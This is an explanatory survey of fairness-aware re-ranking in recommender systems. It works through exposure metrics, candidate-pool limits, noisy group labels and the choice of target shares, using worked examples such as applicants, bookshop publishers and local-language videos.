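# Re-ranking recommendations to share exposure among groups: methods, costs and use against dominant-language content

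## How a recommender divides attention, and where re-ranking acts

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse and orders them for a particular person. YouTube's home page, a music service's suggestions and the list of applicants that a recruiter sees on LinkedIn all come from such systems. The order matters a great deal to the people behind the items, because users look at the top of a list far more than the bottom. Researchers in fair ranking study how a system divides that attention among creators, sellers or job-seekers, and how to divide it differently. Re-ranking, one popular method, leaves the system's predictions as they are and changes the order or membership of the list afterwards.

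This concern predates the methods. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, trace it to papers from 1996 and 2000 on the values built into search engines' rankings, and to studies later that decade of how search engines under-indexed Chinese web pages. The methods followed in quick succession in 2017 and 2018. Burke (2017), in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, identified whose interests are at stake. Ke Yang and Julia Stoyanovich compared groups' shares of the top 10, the top 20 and so on. Meike Zehlike and colleagues required a minimum proportion for a protected group at every cut-off, while Celis and colleagues set a maximum for each group. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, measured attention instead of counting places, and searched for the most useful ranking that meets a condition on exposure. Biega and colleagues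 independently developed a similar idea for individuals instead of groups.

Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) brought language into this discussion with *Empire Amplifier*, an audit of YouTube's recommendations to children in Kyrgyzstan. They found the recommendations tilted away from Kyrgyz, as parents had feared, and suggested that platforms might borrow from fairness research. Videos in one language form a group of items, as the products of small firms do, so the same arithmetic applies, though here the complaint comes from the audience rather than the creators.

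### From catalogue to list

Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, a course page for developers, describes a common architecture with candidate generation, scoring and re-ranking steps. Candidate generation, or retrieval, narrows the whole catalogue to a pool of candidates. Wang and Joachims (2022) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* that a large system may have milliseconds to get through billions of items, so this step needs models that take little compute, and these can be less accurate and more biased than the models in later steps. The candidates usually come from several sources, which Google says include popular or trending items, items that friends liked, and items chosen by geography.

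A single, heavier model then gives every candidate a relevance score, for example the probability that the user will watch a given video, and the system sorts the candidates by score. Re-ranking adjusts that order for things the score leaves out, such as freshness or variety, and a fairness rule works as another adjustment of this kind.

The social network X published the code for its main feed in January 2026, and the feed follows the same outline. According to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026), the system gathers posts from inside and outside the user's network, a model scores them by predicting reactions such as likes and blocks, and the feed shows the highest-scoring posts.

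*TGR* (2026) describes this staged design as the industry's blueprint for a decade, but companies have started to merge the stages. *PLUM* (2025), from YouTube and Google DeepMind, adapts language models to recommendation by turning each item into a short string of tokens that the model can generate. At Yandex Music, *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two layers of ranking with one model, and the number of active users rose by 1.41%.

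So far, a re-ranker still has somewhere to act. The Yandex model still generates a pool of items, scores them and sorts them. It applies no further re-ranking when it serves users, so a fairness step would have to be added, but it could work on the scored pool. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists systems at Taobao, Tmall, JD and Pinterest that pass between 100 and 1,500 generated candidates to a separate ranker. Even OneRec, which can show its own first choices directly to users of the video platform Kuaishou, does better as a candidate generator. Its own top results only matched the old pipeline on time spent in the app (+0.01%), while letting another model choose among its 512 candidates increased that time by 0.54%.

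### Why a small difference in score becomes a large one in exposure

People tend to consider only the first few positions of a ranking, a habit that Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika (2021), in *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*, call position bias. To quantify it, researchers assign each rank a position weight, most often 1/log2(rank + 1). Rank 1 gets a weight of 1, rank 2 gets 0.63 and rank 3 gets 0.5, with smaller drops at each later rank. An item's exposure in one list is the weight of its position, and a group's exposure is the sum of its items' exposures.

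Singh and Joachims built a small example to show what this does. An employer searches for a software engineer, and the system has six applicants to show: three men (group A) and three women (group B). A relevance score of 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who run this search would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by score gives this list:

| Rank | Item | Relevance score | Position weight |
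|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | 0.80 | 1.000 |
| 2 | A2 | 0.79 | 0.631 |
| 3 | A3 | 0.78 | 0.500 |
| 4 | B1 | 0.77 | 0.431 |
| 5 | B2 | 0.76 | 0.387 |
| 6 | B3 | 0.75 | 0.356 |

Group A receives 2.13 units of exposure and group B receives 1.17, about 45% less, although their mean scores differ by only 0.03. The 2018 paper gives the difference as 30%, which does not match the ratio from the formula. That figure may instead be the difference between the groups' shares of total exposure, 64.5% and 35.5%, which is 29 percentage points. Singh and Joachims note in a footnote that the small gap in scores could itself come from bias among 3% of employers. Sorting by score would then greatly reduce group B's visibility to everyone because of the prejudice of a few.

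The 45% figure depends on weighting positions by a logarithm, which is a convention. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) note in *Fairness in Ranking* that the logarithm's base is an empirical choice. Changing the base multiplies every weight by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the comparison between groups, but changing the shape of the curve can. Ekstrand and colleagues treat each set of weights as a model of how people browse, and different models give very different results for the same six applicants. In one model, the chance that a user looks at an item shrinks by a constant factor γ with each step down the list. Group B's exposure is then γ³ times group A's, which is 49% less if γ is 0.8 and 87.5% less if it is 0.5. If users see only the first three items, group B gets no exposure. An auditor who knows how far people scroll on a given screen should use that, and treat the logarithm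 as a fallback.

If the scores are right, no order is more useful to the user than sorting by score. Swapping two items so that the lower-scoring one gets the better position reduces the list's value by the difference in their scores multiplied by the difference in their positions' weights. Information retrieval researchers have known this since the 1970s as the Probability Ranking Principle.

The usual measure of that usefulness is NDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. Multiply each item's relevance by its position weight, add up the results, and divide by the total for the best possible order:

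NDCG = [sum over ranks i of relevance(i) / log2(i + 1)] ÷ [the same sum for the ideal order]

A perfect order scores 1. Some versions put 2^relevance − 1 in place of relevance, which rewards the most relevant items more steeply.

On the six applicants, the sorted list has a total of 2.581. Swapping A3 and B1, at ranks 3 and 4, lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.069, or about 0.0007. This leaves NDCG at 0.9997 and reduces group B's shortfall in exposure from 45% to 40%. Even the worst possible order, with B3 first and A1 last, has an NDCG of 0.984. Moving exposure lowers NDCG very little when scores are this close together, but more when they are far apart. All of these figures assume that the system's own scores are accurate.

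### Fairness to whom

Exposure goes to providers, the sellers, artists, channels or applicants behind the items. Burke distinguished fairness to providers from fairness to consumers, the people reading the list. A system is fair to consumers if, say, men and women with similar qualifications get recommendations of jobs with similar pay, and fair to providers if it spreads opportunity among them. Burke's example of provider fairness is Kiva, a site where people lend to small entrepreneurs through local partners. Its recommender might need to spread capital across the partners despite the lenders' known biases. Some markets need both kinds of fairness. For example, a rental site may owe equal treatment to both minority tenants and minority landlords.

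Providers are at a disadvantage in this scheme because they are passive. A video can be recommended only when a suitable user opens the app, and for a small provider that may happen rarely. Burke also warns that a system can pass a group test by recommending the same few "diverse" items to everyone, which makes the lists look varied but leaves most of the group's members with no exposure. *A Survey on Multisided Fairness in Recommender Systems*, by Shafiloo, Stratigi and Stefanidis, describes the same problem within a single provider's items, where the provider gets plenty of exposure but all of it goes to a couple of popular items.

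The two kinds of fairness can conflict. Whenever re-ranking gives a place to a lower-scoring provider, the user gets a slightly worse recommendation, by the system's estimate.

### Data, training or the finished list

Engineers can intervene at three points, which the literature calls pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. Pre-processing changes the data before the model learns from it. Shafiloo and colleagues describe systems that add synthetic ratings for rarely seen items, or that increase the presence of women artists in the records a music recommender trains on. In-processing changes the training, typically by adding a fairness term to the quantity the model optimises. It can offer stronger guarantees but requires altering the recommender. Post-processing, which includes re-ranking, adjusts the scores or the finished list.

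Companies like post-processing partly because it doesn't require retraining. Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems*, stress that virtually any model can be adjusted this way without changing its training pipeline. LinkedIn's engineers, who built a re-ranker for recruiters' searches, give more reasons in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019). One re-ranker works with many different models, can run as a standalone component, and can run last. Running last matters because products apply business rules after the model has finished, and those rules can undo a balance struck earlier. LinkedIn, for example, removes people who already work at the recruiter's company.

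The LinkedIn team had also found bias hard to remove upstream, since other features of the data encode the same attribute. Language would be a clear example, because a model could still infer a video's language from its title, its channel and its audience's viewing history after the language field was deleted. The team still saw work on data and training as complementary, with the re-ranker as a fail-safe.

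The weak point of re-ranking is the candidate pool. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that re-ranking affects outcomes most directly, because its output is nearly identical to what the user sees, but that it has only a small set of candidates to choose from. If a platform wants ten of the twenty videos on a child's home page to be in the local language, but retrieval has put only four such videos in a pool of five hundred, the re-ranker can show at most four.

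Wang and Joachims call a pool like that "irrecoverably unfair" for two reasons. One is a shortage of relevant items. The other is that many re-ranking rules base their target proportions on the candidates they are given, so if retrieval has already cut a group's numbers, these rules reproduce the cut.

Bower, Lum and colleagues (2022), then at Twitter, showed in *Random Isn't Always Fair* that when some items appear in more users' candidate pools than others, shuffling the candidates at random can leave exposure more unequal than sorting them by score. Suppose each of 100 users has a pool of two videos, a hit that is in every pool and a video that is in no one else's, and the system shows one of them. Choosing at random gives the hit about 50 showings and every other video half a showing on average. If the model scores the video unique to each pool higher, sorting gives each of those 100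 videos one showing and the hit none.

The pool can also deteriorate while the usual measures improve. Chen and colleagues studied the effects of fine-tuning a generative recommender with reinforcement learning, now a standard step. On a dataset of Amazon office products, NDCG over the first ten results rose from 11.6% to 12.6%, but the share of test cases in which the user's actual next item made it into the top 500 fell from 52.8% to 47.7%. The training had penalised plausible items only because a particular user picked something else. The study concerns accuracy, not groups of providers, but a team that watches only the top of the list would similarly miss a group's items disappearing from the pool.

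Wang and Joachims propose changing how the pool itself is chosen. Their method selects the top-scoring items from each group separately, taking enough that the pool will, with high probability, meet a set target for the expected number of relevant items. It estimates that number cautiously from user feedback such as clicks. In tests on a public Microsoft ranking dataset, only the two versions of their method consistently found enough relevant items from every group. When data about a group are scarce, the estimate becomes more cautious and the pool has to grow. Poor data then slow the ranker instead of reducing the group's exposure, which gives the platform a reason to collect better data.

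## Measuring each group's share of exposure

Auditing exposure involves defining the groups, labelling the items, choosing position weights, adding up each group's exposure over many users and comparing the total with a reference share. Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments*, reduce the published measures to the share a group has, the share it should have, and the distance between them. Only the second involves a moral judgement. Ekstrand and colleagues reserve "bias" for a systematic deviation that anyone can measure, and "fairness" for whether the deviation is wrong. If videos in one language get 11 percentage points less exposure than their reference share, that is a bias, but whether anyone should correct it depends on where the reference came from.

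### Counting places and weighting them

Suppose a video service shows five videos to each of two users. Some videos are in the local language (L) and the rest are in the dominant language (D). The reference share for L is 40%.

| Rank | Position weight | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | D | D |
| 2 | 0.631 | D | D |
| 3 | 0.500 | L | D |
| 4 | 0.431 | D | L |
| 5 | 0.387 | L | L |

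The simplest measure counts places. Gómez, Boratto and Salamó (2022), in *Provider Fairness Across Continents in Collaborative Recommender Systems*, call it disparate visibility:

Disparate visibility = average over users of [places held by the group ÷ places in the list] − reference share

Each user gets two local-language videos out of five, which is 40%, so the disparate visibility of L is zero. Disparate exposure replaces places with position weights:

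Disparate exposure = average over users of [position weights of the group's items ÷ all position weights] − reference share

The five weights add up to 2.949. Local-language videos receive 0.887 of that from user 1 and 0.818 from user 2, or 30.1% and 27.7%. The average is 28.9%, so disparate exposure is −0.111. The local-language videos get their full share of places, but those places are near the bottom of the lists. Gómez and colleagues keep the two measures separate for this reason. A platform that reports only visibility can meet its target by putting local-language videos in the last rows of every list.

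A group can be under-exposed or over-exposed depending on the reference share used. In the MovieLens dataset that Gómez and colleagues studied, European films make up 24.7% of the catalogue but receive 19.5% of the ratings. If a recommender gave them 22% of places, they would be under-exposed by 2.7 points relative to their share of the catalogue and over-exposed by 2.5 points relative to their share of ratings.

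*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* uses a ratio instead of a difference. Skew at k looks only at the top k places:

Skew@k = ln(group's share of the top k ÷ reference share)

A skew of zero means the group has its reference share. The logarithm puts a group with twice its reference share as far from zero (+0.69) as a group with half of it (−0.69). For user 1, the skew of L is −0.18 at k = 3, −0.47 at k = 4 and 0 at k = 5. For user 2, the skew at k = 3 is undefined because the top three contain no local-language video, and zero has no logarithm. The software needs a rule for that case. LinkedIn's engineers summarise many groups by reporting the lowest and highest skew among them.

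Published skews are not always comparable. LinkedIn's paper gives a skew of −0.3 for an example in which men make up 40% of the qualified candidates and 20% of the top 100. That is the base-10 logarithm of one half, but the paper defines skew with the natural logarithm, which gives −0.69. Other researchers use the ratio without a logarithm, so 1 rather than 0 means on target.

Skew also changes with k, as user 1's list shows. If 25 results fit on a page, k = 25 is a sensible choice. The normalised discounted KL divergence, or NDKL, covers every cut-off instead. At each rank i, it compares the mix of groups in the top i with the reference mix, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It then averages the results using the position weights:

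KL(i) = sum over groups of [share of top i × ln(share of top i ÷ reference share)]

NDKL = [sum over ranks i of weight(i) × KL(i)] ÷ [sum of the weights]

For user 1, the divergences at ranks 1 to 5 are 0.511, 0.511, 0.009, 0.050 and 0, which gives an NDKL of 0.29. User 2's divergences differ only at rank 3, where the value is 0.511, and the NDKL is 0.38. User 2's list is therefore further from the reference, although both lists contain the same number of local-language videos.

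No real list can reach the ideal NDKL score of 0, because the top place goes to a single video in a single language. The best possible order here, D L D L D, scores 0.18, so 0.29 and 0.38 should be compared with that. NDKL also doesn't show which group is losing exposure. If two groups each have a reference share of 50%, excluding either one gives the same score, so an auditor who reports NDKL should report the skews too.

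### Inequality between groups and within them

These measures treat a group as a block, and a group can reach its reference share with one star taking nearly all of it. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, look at individual providers first and at groups afterwards. They borrow the Generalized Entropy Index (GEI) from welfare economics, where it measures inequality of income. Each provider's score, e, is the average exposure of the items in its catalogue, so that a large catalogue doesn't raise the score by itself. With M providers and a mean score of ē:

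GEI(α) = 1 ÷ [M × α × (α − 1)] × sum over providers of [(e/ē)^α − 1]

This formula would divide by zero at α = 0 and α = 1, so logarithmic versions replace it at those values. The index is 0 when all providers have the same score.

The sensitivity parameter α determines which end of the distribution affects the measure most. Say five providers share 50 units of exposure. In system X, one provider gets 1 unit and the others get 12.25 each. In system Y, one provider gets 24 and the others get 6.5 each. At α = 0, which gives more weight to providers with very little exposure, X is more unequal (0.298 against 0.170). At α = 2, which gives more weight to providers with a great deal, Y is more unequal (0.245 against 0.101). Both results are valid, so an auditor has to decide whether it matters more that one provider gets very little exposure or that one gets far more than the rest.

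The index also splits exactly into two parts. To get inequality between groups, give every provider its group's mean score and compute the index again. What remains is inequality within groups. Here are two systems, each with two local-language channels and two dominant-language channels:

| System | Local 1 | Local 2 | Dominant 1 | Dominant 2 | GEI(2) | Between groups | Within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
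| A | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |

The same four numbers appear in both rows, so the totals match at every α. A language target would remedy system A by moving exposure from dominant-language channels to local ones. It would change nothing in system B, where the languages already have equal exposure. There, the platform would have to spread exposure among channels in the same language.

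Li and colleagues tested the index on data from Steam (games, grouped by publisher), Amazon's video game category (grouped by brand) and BeerAdvocate (grouped by brewery). They applied eight fairness methods to each of two standard recommenders, LightGCN and SASRec. Four of the methods change the training and four re-rank the list. They tuned every method to keep about 90% of the original recommender's NDCG on validation data, so that no method could look fairer just by giving up more accuracy. Then they ranked the methods by GEI at α = 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.

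The paper describes reversals as frequent but gives no overall rate. On Steam with SASRec, 12 of the 28 possible pairs of methods swapped order between α = 0 and α = 2. Seven of these swaps recurred in all five runs, four in four runs, and one in a single run. In the published averages for Amazon with LightGCN, 6 of 28 pairs swapped. The top method was more stable than the rest of the order. On Steam and Amazon, one method came first at every α for each recommender, though not the same method each time. On BeerAdvocate the top method changed. With SASRec, a re-ranker called FairRec was best at α = 0 and 0.5, and another, ElasticRank, was best at 1 and 2. FairRec scored better on the Gini coefficient and ElasticRank on Shannon entropy, the two popular single-number measures.

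A single measure can also miss harm to the providers with the least exposure. On the Amazon dataset with the LightGCN model, the FOCF method improved the Gini coefficient from 0.918 to 0.894, but GEI(0), which is more sensitive to those providers, worsened from 9.5 to 13.2.

Re-rankers with similar total inequality can differ in how much of it lies between groups and how much within them. On the Amazon data, CPFair and PMMF had similar total inequality at α = 0 (0.35 and 0.30). When Li and colleagues grouped brands by catalogue size, CPFair's remaining inequality lay mostly within groups, while PMMF's was more evenly divided. The split also depends on how the groups are defined. On Steam, most inequality lay within groups when publishers were grouped by catalogue size, but a much larger part lay between groups when they were grouped by how much people played their games. The split is arithmetic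 and doesn't identify the cause of the inequality.

GEI(0) uses the logarithm of each provider's exposure, which is undefined for the many providers with no exposure. In one run on Steam, SASRec left 23 of 42 publishers with none. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a tiny constant to every score, but the result depends on the constant. Raising it from a trillionth of the mean to a millionth cut SASRec's GEI(0) from 15.4 to 7.9 and reversed the ranking of FOCF and PMMF. The number of providers with no exposure is easier to understand and doesn't depend on a constant, so any audit should report it alongside GEI(0).

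### Groups that are too coarse, or that overlap

Gómez and colleagues had earlier divided films into American and non-American, and built a re-ranker that gave non-American films their share. When they divided the same films by continent, large disparities remained, and the continents with the fewest films fared worst. Non-American films make up 30% of the MovieLens catalogue and European films 25%, so a recommender could come close to the non-American target without showing any films from Asia or Africa.

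Dividing films into finer groups makes exposure harder to measure. The catalogue has films from more than 60 countries, but a list has only 20 places. Even when films are grouped by continent, Africa's 0.38% of the catalogue amounts to one place in every 13 lists. A single list can't be judged fair or unfair to a group that small, so the group's exposure has to be totalled over many lists.

Data cleaning can unintentionally make the groups coarser. Before computing the index, Li and colleagues merged 614 small breweries, which together accounted for 21.5% of the beers, into one artificial provider. They acknowledge that this may hide disparities among small providers.

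Some items belong to more than one group, such as a film co-produced by French and US companies. If the film counts fully towards both continents, the shares add up to more than 100%. If it counts half towards each, they add up to 100%, but a continent that mostly makes co-productions looks smaller than it is. Gómez and colleagues define their groups so that a film can belong to several, yet their published shares add up to 100%, so they presumably split such films between groups or assigned each to one. The GEI can be split exactly only if every provider is in a single group. Putting mixed items, such as bilingual videos, in a separate category meets that condition and keeps them visible.

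People can belong to several groups at once, so a list can have its full share of women and of Black applicants and still have almost no Black women. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) therefore measures every combination of race and gender separately, which makes the groups smaller and the labels harder to get right.

### Missing and guessed labels

Labelling a whole catalogue by hand is usually too expensive. Kırnap and colleagues found that labelling only some items and dropping the rest from the lists before measuring consistently overstates the disparity. The labelled items move up to fill the gaps, and a list with only a few items left can differ greatly from the reference by chance.

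They instead choose the sample so that items near the top are more likely to be labelled, then correct for that choice. An item that had a one in five chance of selection counts five times in the estimate. In simulations with labels for 10% of items, the typical error in a group's exposure was 0.034, against 0.141 when they dropped the unlabelled items. Sampling evenly from the whole list gave a slightly larger error, 0.042, because it uses labels on positions that hardly affect exposure.

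Many companies guess people's group labels, for example by inferring race from a surname. *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* (Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which four applicants are ranked Bob, Charles, Alicia, Clair, with both men above both women. If a classifier labels Charles a woman and Clair a man, the order appears to be man, woman, woman, man, which looks perfectly balanced. The paper also proves that, without assumptions about how the errors arise, no one can use guessed labels to distinguish a perfectly fair ranking from a maximally unfair one.

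With the right assumption, a correction is simple. Let p be the fraction of other items that the classifier wrongly puts in the group, and q the fraction of the group's items that it misses. If an item's chance of a wrong label depends only on its true group, and not on its score, then:

true share = (measured share − p) ÷ (1 − p − q)

Suppose the classifier misses 20% of the group's items and wrongly adds 5% of everything else. A group with 2% of exposure will appear to have 6.5%, more than three times its real share, because 4.9 points of that come from other groups' items. The formula recovers the 2%. This kind of error distorts the shares of small groups most, and audits are often meant to protect those groups.

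Ghazimatin and colleagues tested the correction on data about authors and footballers, guessing gender and nationality from names. The corrected measures were much closer to the true values than the uncorrected ones. The formula becomes unstable as p + q approaches 1, where the classifier does no better than chance. It also fails if error rates vary with rank. Successful channels might fill in their details more carefully, so that the classifier makes fewer mistakes at the top of the list. Hand-labelling a small sample, weighted towards the top ranks, would show whether this is happening.

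Inferred labels do more damage when a re-ranker acts on them. Ghosh and colleagues ran one of LinkedIn's re-ranking algorithms on lists of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrians, using labels from five real tools that infer race or gender from names or photographs. On the chess data, every list re-ranked with inferred labels was much less fair than the one re-ranked with accurate labels, and one was less fair than the original list. In that case, the tool had labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic men. They took places the algorithm had allotted to Hispanic men, leaving actual Hispanic men with less representation than in the original list. Errors could also raise a group's representation. Among the founders, one tool mislabelled three high-scoring Black men, and the algorithm compensated by moving two low-scoring Black men to very high ranks.

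NDCG barely changed in any of this, so a team that watched only ranking quality would have had no warning. Ghosh and colleagues advise against feeding inferred labels to a fair-ranking algorithm unless the labels are extremely accurate.

Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, report more hopeful results. Their algorithm uses the probability that an item belongs to each group instead of assigning the item to its most likely group. An item with a 70% chance of being in a group counts as 0.7 of a place, and the algorithm limits the expected number of places for each group. In their tests it produced fairer rankings than methods that relied on fixed labels. If two groups are each supposed to fill half the places, uncertainty about the labels means that a group may exceed its half of the top k by a factor of roughly 1 + 1/√k, and they prove that no algorithm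 can significantly improve on this limit. The excess is about 10% for the top 100 but about 50% for the top four, so uncertain labels do the most harm in the places that carry the most exposure. The guarantee also assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that errors on different items are independent, which is not the case if a classifier mislabels every video from the same channel.

### Weights that don't match real viewing

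Ghosh and colleagues consider logarithmic weights unrealistic for long lists, because the item at rank 300 still gets 12% of the first item's attention. They use a curve in which attention shrinks by 1.5% with each rank, which leaves about 1% at rank 300. But it also gives the item at rank 20 three quarters of the first item's attention, compared with 23% under logarithmic weights. Their curve suits a recruiter who works through hundreds of names better than it suits someone glancing at a phone.

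Averages can also hide differences between groups when lists are long. *R-Fairness* (Balzotti, Firmani and colleagues, 2025) examines whose reviews appear first on Yelp and Amazon, where a single restaurant or product can have a very long list of reviews. Average exposure per review was low and nearly identical for every sizeable group, even when some groups were clearly more visible. The paper instead divides a group's exposure by the most it could have had if all its members were at the top. User 1's local-language videos get 0.887 of a possible 1.631, or 54%, while the dominant-language videos get 97%. However, a group that fills most of a list will score highly in almost any order, so the ratio works best for comparing groups of similar size.

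The idea of a list fits autoplay even less well. If the next video starts automatically and the viewer never looks at the alternatives, the first item gets all the exposure. For the two users above, local-language exposure falls from 28.9% to zero. If each of them lets the first three videos play, it is 33% for user 1 and zero for user 2, an average of 17%. If the system builds a new list after every video, the sequence that plays may not match any list an auditor recorded at the start. In that case it makes more sense to treat each video played as a list of one and add up the exposure over the session.

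An endless feed shows one item at a time, so an item's position affects its exposure mainly through how far people scroll. A platform can get scroll depth from its logs, but an outside auditor has to assume it or collect it from volunteers. Using time watched instead of assumed position weights mixes what the system offered with what the viewer chose. If viewers skip local-language videos after two seconds, time watched will be low even if the feed includes plenty of them. Counting both the items shown and the time spent on each helps distinguish whether a group's videos get little viewing time because the feed rarely shows them or because viewers skip them.

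## Choosing the share each group should get

An auditor compares a group's exposure with a reference share, which becomes a target if a platform commits to reaching it. The target can't be chosen from data alone. Li and colleagues note that it can be uniform or follow relevance or catalogue size, and that each option carries different moral assumptions. Singh and Joachims doubt that one definition suits every ranking. Books that a library user isn't looking for have little claim to a place in the search results, but job applicants have a stronger claim to attention.

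### Eight targets for one bookshop

Suppose an online bookshop sells titles from three publishers. For a typical shopper, retrieval puts 100 titles in the candidate pool. The relevance score is the probability that the shopper will buy a title after seeing it, and a title counts as qualified if it scores at least 0.25. (Real shops would have much lower scores, but these keep the arithmetic simple.)

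| | Large publisher | Medium publisher | Small publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles in the catalogue | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Titles in the candidate pool | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Average relevance score in the pool | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Qualified titles in the pool | 51 | 18 | 6 |
| Share of past sales | 80% | 18% | 2% |

Each row of the next table applies a different target to this shop. A publisher's share is its value for the quantity in the second column, divided by the total for all three publishers.

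| Target | Exposure is proportional to | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average exposure | titles in the pool | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Relevance | titles in the pool × average score | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Qualified pool | qualified titles | 68% | 24% | 8% |
| Catalogue | titles in the catalogue | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Past interactions | past sales | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Worst-off publisher, by exposure | the same amount for each publisher | 33% | 33% | 33% |
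| Worst-off publisher, by sales | 1 ÷ average score | 26% | 21% | 53% |
| Differing needs | agreed gain ÷ gain per unit of exposure | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The small publisher's share ranges from 2% to 53% depending on the target, so a platform's promise to share exposure fairly means very little until the platform names its target.

### Counting titles

The simplest target gives every group the same average exposure per item:

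exposure of A ÷ number of items in A = exposure of B ÷ number of items in B

Singh and Joachims call this demographic parity. It doesn't use relevance scores, so prejudice in the scores can't reduce a group's share. On a version of their six-applicant example, it lowered DCG, the total that NDCG normalises, from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or 0.4%. But a group's share also stays the same when its members really are less relevant. If the three women had scores of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 and the men stayed around 0.8, the rule would produce the same ranking, with an unsuitable applicant in roughly every second place, and NDCG would fall by about a fifth.

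Catalogue share applies the same idea to everything the platform holds. The medium publisher gets a larger share this way because retrieval selected only one in 15 of its titles, against about one in nine of the large publisher's. Unlike a target based on the pool, a catalogue target is unaffected by that cut. The argument for catalogue share is proportional representation. In an example from Zehlike and colleagues, an admissions officer wants the proportion of women among the selected applicants to match their proportion among all applicants.

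The trouble is that a catalogue target rewards volume. If the large publisher uploaded 1,000 cheap reprints, its target would rise from 60% to 80% and the small publisher's would halve to 5%. A platform can respond by counting only items that meet some standard, which leads to the qualified pool:

target share = qualified items in the group ÷ all qualified items

LinkedIn's engineers used this reference in their example of skew. Unsuitable items don't add to their group's target, and small differences in score among the items that qualify don't affect it. Someone still has to choose the minimum score, and that choice can greatly change a small group's target. If the small publisher's six qualified titles all score between 0.25 and 0.30, raising the minimum to 0.30 cuts its target from 8% to zero.

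### Trusting the relevance scores

A platform can avoid setting a bar by giving each group exposure in proportion to its relevance:

average exposure of A ÷ average relevance of A = average exposure of B ÷ average relevance of B

Each group's share of exposure then equals its share of the total relevance. In the six-applicant example from the first section, the men would get 51% of exposure and the women 49%, instead of the 64.5% and 35.5% they get when applicants are sorted by score. Singh and Joachims propose this as a remedy for winner-take-all rankings, in which a tiny advantage brings a large reward. They add that people often treat results as a sample of the world. Someone who searches for "CEO" pictures may expect roughly the real proportion of women, which sorting by relevance may not provide.

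They also define a version in which each group's click rate is proportional to its relevance. Clicks are exposure multiplied by relevance, so if exposure is even within each group, this version gives every group the same average exposure. Making clicks proportional to relevance can therefore produce different shares from making exposure proportional to relevance.

Both versions depend on the scores. If the women's slightly lower scores reflect the prejudice of 3% of employers, sorting turns that prejudice into 45% less exposure for them, and a proportional target turns it into 4% less. A proportional target stops a small bias from growing, but it still passes on bias of any size. If the bookshop's model underrates the small publisher's titles by half, that publisher gets 5% of exposure when accurate scores would have given it 9.5%. An audit using the same scores would show the target met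 exactly.

Singh and Joachims assume that the true relevances are known, and they point to methods that correct for position's effect on clicks. Those methods help when people ignored an item because it was far down the list, but not when they saw it and rejected it out of prejudice.

Zehlike and colleagues trace the disagreement to two beliefs about scores, taken from earlier work by Friedler and colleagues. People who believe that "what you see is what you get" think measurements reflect people's real qualities with little distortion, so they have good reason to choose a relevance target. People who believe that "we are all equal" think any difference between groups' scores comes from biased measurement, which gives them good reason to choose equal average exposure. Zehlike and colleagues use the example of the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test. In 2015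 Black test-takers averaged 428 and White test-takers 534, a gap that many people attribute to racial and class inequalities early in life. No dataset can show which belief is right, because nobody observes the underlying quality directly.

### When the scores are less certain for one group

Scores can be unbiased on average and still put a group at a disadvantage. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2024) gives the example of a college with 500 places and 12,000 applicants. The college has plenty of data about the 10,000 applicants from the majority group, and its model gives 1,000 of them a 90% chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 1% chance. The college has little data about the 2,000 minority applicants, so the model gives each of them a 10% chance. These probabilities are accurate on average and imply that about 990 majority applicants and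 200 minority applicants are qualified.

Staff review applicants in ranked order and admit everyone they find qualified until the places run out. The arithmetic for four ways of ordering the reviews is:

| Order of review | Reviews needed | Admitted from the majority | Admitted from the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score first | 556 | 500 | 0 |
| In proportion to group size | 652 | 489 | 11 |
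| Equal fraction of each group's qualified people | 1,303 | 416 | 84 |
| Random lottery | 5,042 | 416 | 84 |

Sorting by score fills the class before anyone reads a minority application. Reserving reviews in proportion to group size hardly helps, because nine out of ten minority applicants reviewed turn out to be unqualified. Setting the share by relevance gives almost the same result, since the minority group has 17% of both the total relevance and the applicants.

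Rastogi and Joachims propose the rule in the third row, which they call equal-opportunity ranking. For every cut-off k, it requires that:

expected qualified people from A in the top k ÷ expected qualified people in A = the same ratio for B

They justify it by comparing it with a lottery, a long-standing way to share out scarce places. A lottery gives the qualified members of both groups the same chance, but it wastes most of the reviewers' time. Equal-opportunity ranking gives the two groups the same chances as the lottery with about a quarter of the reviews. It still needs more than twice as many reviews as sorting by score, so a college has to decide whether fairness to the minority group is worth the extra reviews.

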